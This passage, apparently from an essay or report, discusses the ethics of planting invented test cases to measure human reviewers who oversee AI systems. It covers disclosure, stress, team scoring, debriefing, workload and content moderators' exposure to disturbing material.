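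Telling reviewers that 2% of their cases are invented removes most of the deception, because they then know that their job includes being tested. It probably has little effect on the measurement. Telling reviewers isn't the same as getting their consent, but the company can come closer to consent by agreeing the rules with staff representatives and letting anyone who strongly objects move to other work without a penalty.

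Announcing the programme could add to reviewers' stress, because those who know about it may wonder whether every difficult case is a test. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in reviewers of AI systems. The consequences of failing probably matter more than the test itself. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear what will happen if it later proves right, and a reviewer who expects punishment for false alarms would have the same fear. Promising not to penalise individual results should therefore reduce stress more than announcing the programme increases it.

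Team scores protect reviewers from unfair discipline only if managers can't go back to the individual results later. Good reviewers miss probes too, so a rule that gives a warning after three misses in a year would warn nearly all of them. The manufacturer should set written limits on how individual results are used, and delete those results once the reviewer has received feedback. In a team of five, even the team score can prompt a search for the weakest member, so the control team should report likely causes along with the score.

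Extremely poor results are harder to handle, because leaving the reviewer in the job also puts other people at risk. The company could first check the reviewer's workload and recent real decisions, and then arrange an announced test. Any dismissal would then be based on evidence the reviewer had a chance to respond to, rather than on a handful of hidden test cases.

Debriefing is the most important safeguard against distrust, and the Minnesota researchers left it out. At the manufacturer, the control team should explain why it chose each case, admit which probes were badly made, and say what the company has changed as a result. If the debriefings only list reviewers' mistakes, reviewers will reasonably conclude that the programme exists to catch them out. Even with debriefing, reviewers may still mistake an honest colleague's strange request for a test, which is another reason to decide every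 case as if it were real.

Probes take time from real cases, and none of the four parts of the compromise gives reviewers more time. Since probes count towards reviewers' workload, the manufacturer has to reduce their other work or accept slower reviews. If reviewers already have too little time to read the files, the manufacturer should fix that before it spends money on measuring how the lack of time affects their reviews.

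**Disturbing material.** According to the EDPS, content moderators sometimes have to look at violence or child abuse, often without mental health support. An invented scene can distress a moderator as much as a real one, and announcing the programme or scoring the team doesn't make the scene less distressing. The company can count probes towards limits on exposure and follow the EDPS's advice on breaks after demanding decisions. It can also use milder cases or written descriptions, but it will then have no detection rate for the worst material. Having a second moderator re-check real decisions would fill part of that gap but expose another person to the same images, so the company may have to accept not knowing the rate.
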